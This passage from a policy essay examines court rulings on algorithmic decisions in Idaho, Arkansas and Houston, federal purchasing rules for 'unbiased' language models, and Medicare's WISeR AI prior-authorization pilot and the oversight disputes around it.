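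The teachers' claim that dismissing them over scores they couldn't check violated due process could therefore go to trial. Smith dismissed their other claims, including that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching, because the constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools" and the teachers' own expert had agreed that the scores correlated with a teacher's effect on test results.

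Smith wrote that the proper remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". SAS could keep its code secret, but the district would have to stop using the scores for such decisions. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016, and it later settled the lawsuit. The American Federation of Teachers, the union's national parent, said this ended dismissals based on such scores in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

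The union sued again in 2023 over a later appraisal system, arguing that the district's appointed managers had ignored a state law that gives teachers a say in designing such systems (Houston Federation of Teachers, 2023). Like the state case in Arkansas, this dispute was about how officials had adopted a system.

### What each kind of ruling can fix

| Case | What people couldn't find out | Legal ground | What officials could still do |
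|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Why their budgets fell; copies of the booklet for an appeal | Due process | Use a formula after improving and testing it |
| Arkansas, federal court | Why their hours fell | Due process | Keep the algorithm and explain each cut |
| Arkansas, state court | That the proposed rule included an algorithm | Rulemaking | Readopt the same algorithm with proper notice |
| Houston | The equations, code and data behind a score | Due process | Use scores that teachers could check, or none |

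Due process protects people who stand to lose something they already have, such as a benefit or a job under contract. It would have been little help to most people in SyRI, the Dutch fraud detection system, because officials only searched their data. A ruling on rulemaking procedure protects everyone the rule covers, but it depends on how officials announced the formula, so a court can strike down an accurate formula or allow an inaccurate one.

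Unlike Spain's Supreme Court, neither the Idaho nor the Houston judge ordered the release of source code. Releasing a few pages in confidence, as in Idaho, works when those pages contain the possible errors. It would have done little for Houston's teachers, whose scores depended on other people's data, so Smith's remedy was better there. That remedy also gives suppliers a reason to make their products easier to check, since a government can't safely buy a secret formula for such decisions.

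### Whether "objective" deflected anyone

None of the courts accepted a description of a formula in place of evidence. In Idaho, the state told the judge that its sample was sound, and he examined how it had chosen the records. Smith rejected the Houston school district's claim that it gave teachers enough information about their scores. He deferred to the district on whether the scores were rational, but the legal standard on that question is low regardless of what a district calls its system.

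Houston's school board defined an "ineffective" teacher as one with a low EVAAS score, then monitored how many ineffective teachers left. This resembles what Stevenson called a persuasive definition, because the word keeps its ordinary force while its meaning narrows to a low score. But the board made the definition openly, so it could hardly claim to have been misled.

In Arkansas the department did more damage by leaving the algorithm out of its rulemaking notice than by calling it "objective". If the department had mentioned an "objective" algorithm in the notice, recipients would at least have known that there was one. The word mattered more to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, supervises Medicaid and pays about 70% of the programme's cost. CMS had approved the programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective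 tool. In June 2018 a CMS official wrote that the agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", and the state then cited this in court as a reason not to go back to nurses' decisions.

Legal Aid replied that federal rules didn't require an algorithm and that nurses had used their discretion until 2016. CMS may have preferred standard methods, but there is no sign that it asked how the state had set the hours. The evidence doesn't show whether CMS approved the algorithm because the state called it objective. If it did, that was deflection, although CMS is part of the executive rather than an independent overseer.

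### What "unbiased" means in federal purchasing

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that required agencies to buy large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, only if they follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first is truth-seeking, which means that models answer factual questions accurately and indicate when an answer is uncertain. The second is neutrality, which means that models are nonpartisan and that developers don't deliberately build in ideological judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them. On 11 December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued a memorandum that turned these principles into purchasing rules.

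"Unbiased" here means free of political slant. In the Dutch and British cases it meant that a system didn't wrongly flag some groups more often than others, and a model could be unbiased in one sense but not the other. The memorandum covers only language models, so it wouldn't apply to Idaho's budget program or a statistical fraud score, and it gives citizens no new right to sue. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, so vendors may reasonably wonder whether the government will apply the principle equally to all political views.

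Each agency judges whether the models it buys comply. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) reports that vendors must at least state inappropriate uses of a model and supply summary documents (model, system or data cards). They must also give users a way to report answers that break the principles. Hickok, whose organisation campaigns on AI policy, calls the memorandum "a good starting point" but objects that vendors evaluate their own products, with no fixed level of detail and no requirement for independent tests. Users' complaints mostly go to the vendor.

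Agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and most leading developers already had contracts. Hickok's main example is Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI. A coalition including Hickok's organisation told OMB that Grok had produced conspiracy theories and Holocaust denial talking points, yet the government expanded its use. This gap should narrow as existing contracts expire. OpenAI's contract ran until August 2026, and xAI's 18-month contract, signed in September 2025, ends in early 2027.

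Many language models can now search for sources and run calculations, so Hickok goes too far in claiming that they have no means of determining facts. An agency can test their accuracy with questions whose answers it knows. Neutrality is harder to test because people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

The rules have a reasonable defence, since an agency can cancel a contract for a model more quickly than most courts can provide a remedy. The order also tells OMB to avoid demanding trade secrets such as model weights where practicable. Detailed paperwork would add time and cost, although Hickok found that more than 20 procurement officials wanted stronger evaluations. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told a Senate subcommittee that the consequences of selling the government an inaccurate model were "pretty harsh". Hickok replied that the government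 had not acted on them.

### AI reviews in Medicare

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, traditionally let doctors perform most procedures without advance approval. On 1 January 2026 CMS began requiring advance approval for more than a dozen procedures in six states, under a pilot called WISeR that will run until the end of 2031. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) calls it one of the largest expansions of advance approval in traditional Medicare's history.

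Private companies review the requests, and CMS invited them to use AI, but a clinician must review every denial. In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, Hanson (2026) reports that CMS says it chose services that may be fraudulent, wasteful or of little value to patients. Hanson also cites an estimate that waste accounts for about a quarter of US health spending.

The companies earn a share of the savings when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim, but they lose that payment if the patient wins an appeal. This safeguard depends on patients appealing. If a company wrongly denied 100 requests and 10 patients appealed and won, it could still be paid for the other 90.

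In March 2026, EFF sued under the Freedom of Information Act for records of the WISeR programme. The group said little was known about the programme's AI and warned of unjustified and even discriminatory denials. CMS has since released records in at least two batches. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, announced about 1,000 pages in September, including contracts, internal status reports and complaints from providers. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, announced more than 800 pages in October. No judge appears to have ruled on the case.

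The October records include letters in which CMS challenged four of the six companies. It told one that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although the limit for an initial decision was three days. It asked another about "denial patterns that raise questions". EFF says the records show widespread delays and denials, and reports of harm to patients, but Hanson notes that the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. The letters do show CMS supervising its contractors. Two of the companies blamed the problems largely on a rushed start.

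The dispute in Congress, like the one in Arkansas, has been about how the agency adopted its programme. Four senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, whether the notice launching WISeR was a rule. On 12 May 2026 GAO (2026) concluded that it was, so CMS should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. Hanson reports that GAO also found that the notice effectively transferred authority over some payment decisions to the companies.

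That finding made a repeal resolution possible, but in July the Senate voted 46 to 50 along party lines against taking it up. Democrats had also written to CMS in June asking for more data (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). The Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a ban on funding WISeR, but the bill containing it stalled. Congress may soon return to the question, because the stopgap law funding the government in that bill's place expires on 11 December and Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027.

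### Testing the newer claims

The government describes its purchasing rules as a way to increase public trust, and Kratsios gave a Senate subcommittee an assurance about what would happen to vendors who broke them. Hickok's evidence about Grok casts doubt on that assurance, but no one has shown that senators asked fewer questions because of it. The more likely risk is inside the agencies, where an official who receives a vendor's card describing a model as neutral might reasonably treat it as proof of compliance, since the memorandum doesn't require an independent test. Hickok's article doesn't document a case of this, and an agency could avoid the problem by testing models itself.

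Like the British assurance, CMS's assurance about clinicians raises the question of what the human does. The companies handle the reviews, so a clinician who confirms a denial presumably works for a business that benefits from it. The assurance didn't satisfy the senators who went to GAO or the House committee that voted to cut off the funding. Party loyalty explains the Senate vote better than any claim about the programme does.

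Secrecy limited what the public knew in the programme's first months, and EFF had to sue for the records. The letters still don't show how often clinicians rejected denials the software recommended. If CMS collects that figure, Congress could use it to judge how useful the human review is.
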